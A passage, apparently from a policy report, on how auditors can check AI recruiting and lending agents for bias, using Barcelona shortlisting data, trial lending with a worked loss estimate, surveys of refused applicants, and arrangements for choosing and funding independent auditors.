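The auditor draws cases at random from the agent's complete log, including those of people who only asked a question, and checks them against the original documents. One sample is not enough, because audits in different years can give very different impressions. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate halved.

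Auditing takes staff time and requires sensitive data. A quarter of the Barcelona records lacked the candidate's gender. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since July 2026, allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias under narrow conditions. A deployer could still keep awkward conversations out of the log, so the auditor needs a second source, such as email or telephone records.

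#### Find out what happened to people who were refused

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns against counting people whom an employer never contacted or hired as failures, because their outcomes are missing. An auditor could survey a random sample of people who were refused or gave up, and ask whether they found similar work or a loan elsewhere.

A lender can learn more from trial lending of the kind the Brookings Institution suggested. If the invented lender, which earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $4,500 on a default, approves 200 refused applicants whose risk of default is 15%, it should expect to lose

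200 × (0.15 × $4,500 − 0.85 × $500) = $50,000.

Lending to some applicants the model would refuse may be worth the losses if it shows that the model overestimates one group's risk, though borrowers who default are also harmed. The lender could make its refusals look right by choosing the weakest applicants for the trial, so the auditor should choose them at random. Surveys can also be skewed, because the people who are easiest to reach may have done better than the rest. Bail researchers avoided both problems by comparing judges who were assigned cases at random, but an auditor can't make that comparison with a single agent that applies one rule.

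#### Share the choice of auditor

Upstart chose its monitor jointly with a critic and a civil rights organisation. A regulator can also carry out audits itself. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports that the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited providers of recruitment AI and made almost 300 recommendations. The regulator found that some tools let recruiters filter people by protected characteristics and some guessed candidates' sex or ethnicity.

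Independent auditors need pay, technical skill and a way to protect the trade secrets they see. They can also have interests of their own. For example, the Barcelona paper recommends continuous evaluation with help from independent providers, and Galdón-Clavell's organisation, Eticas, conducts audits. Paying auditors from a common fund and rotating them would make them less dependent on any one company.

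A company can also accept an auditor but restrict what the auditor sees. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell had five years of the agency's records but not TalentClue's matching rules, because the vendor had not shared them with the agency either. An employer that rents an agent would need to secure access to such rules in the contract, before it depends on the vendor.
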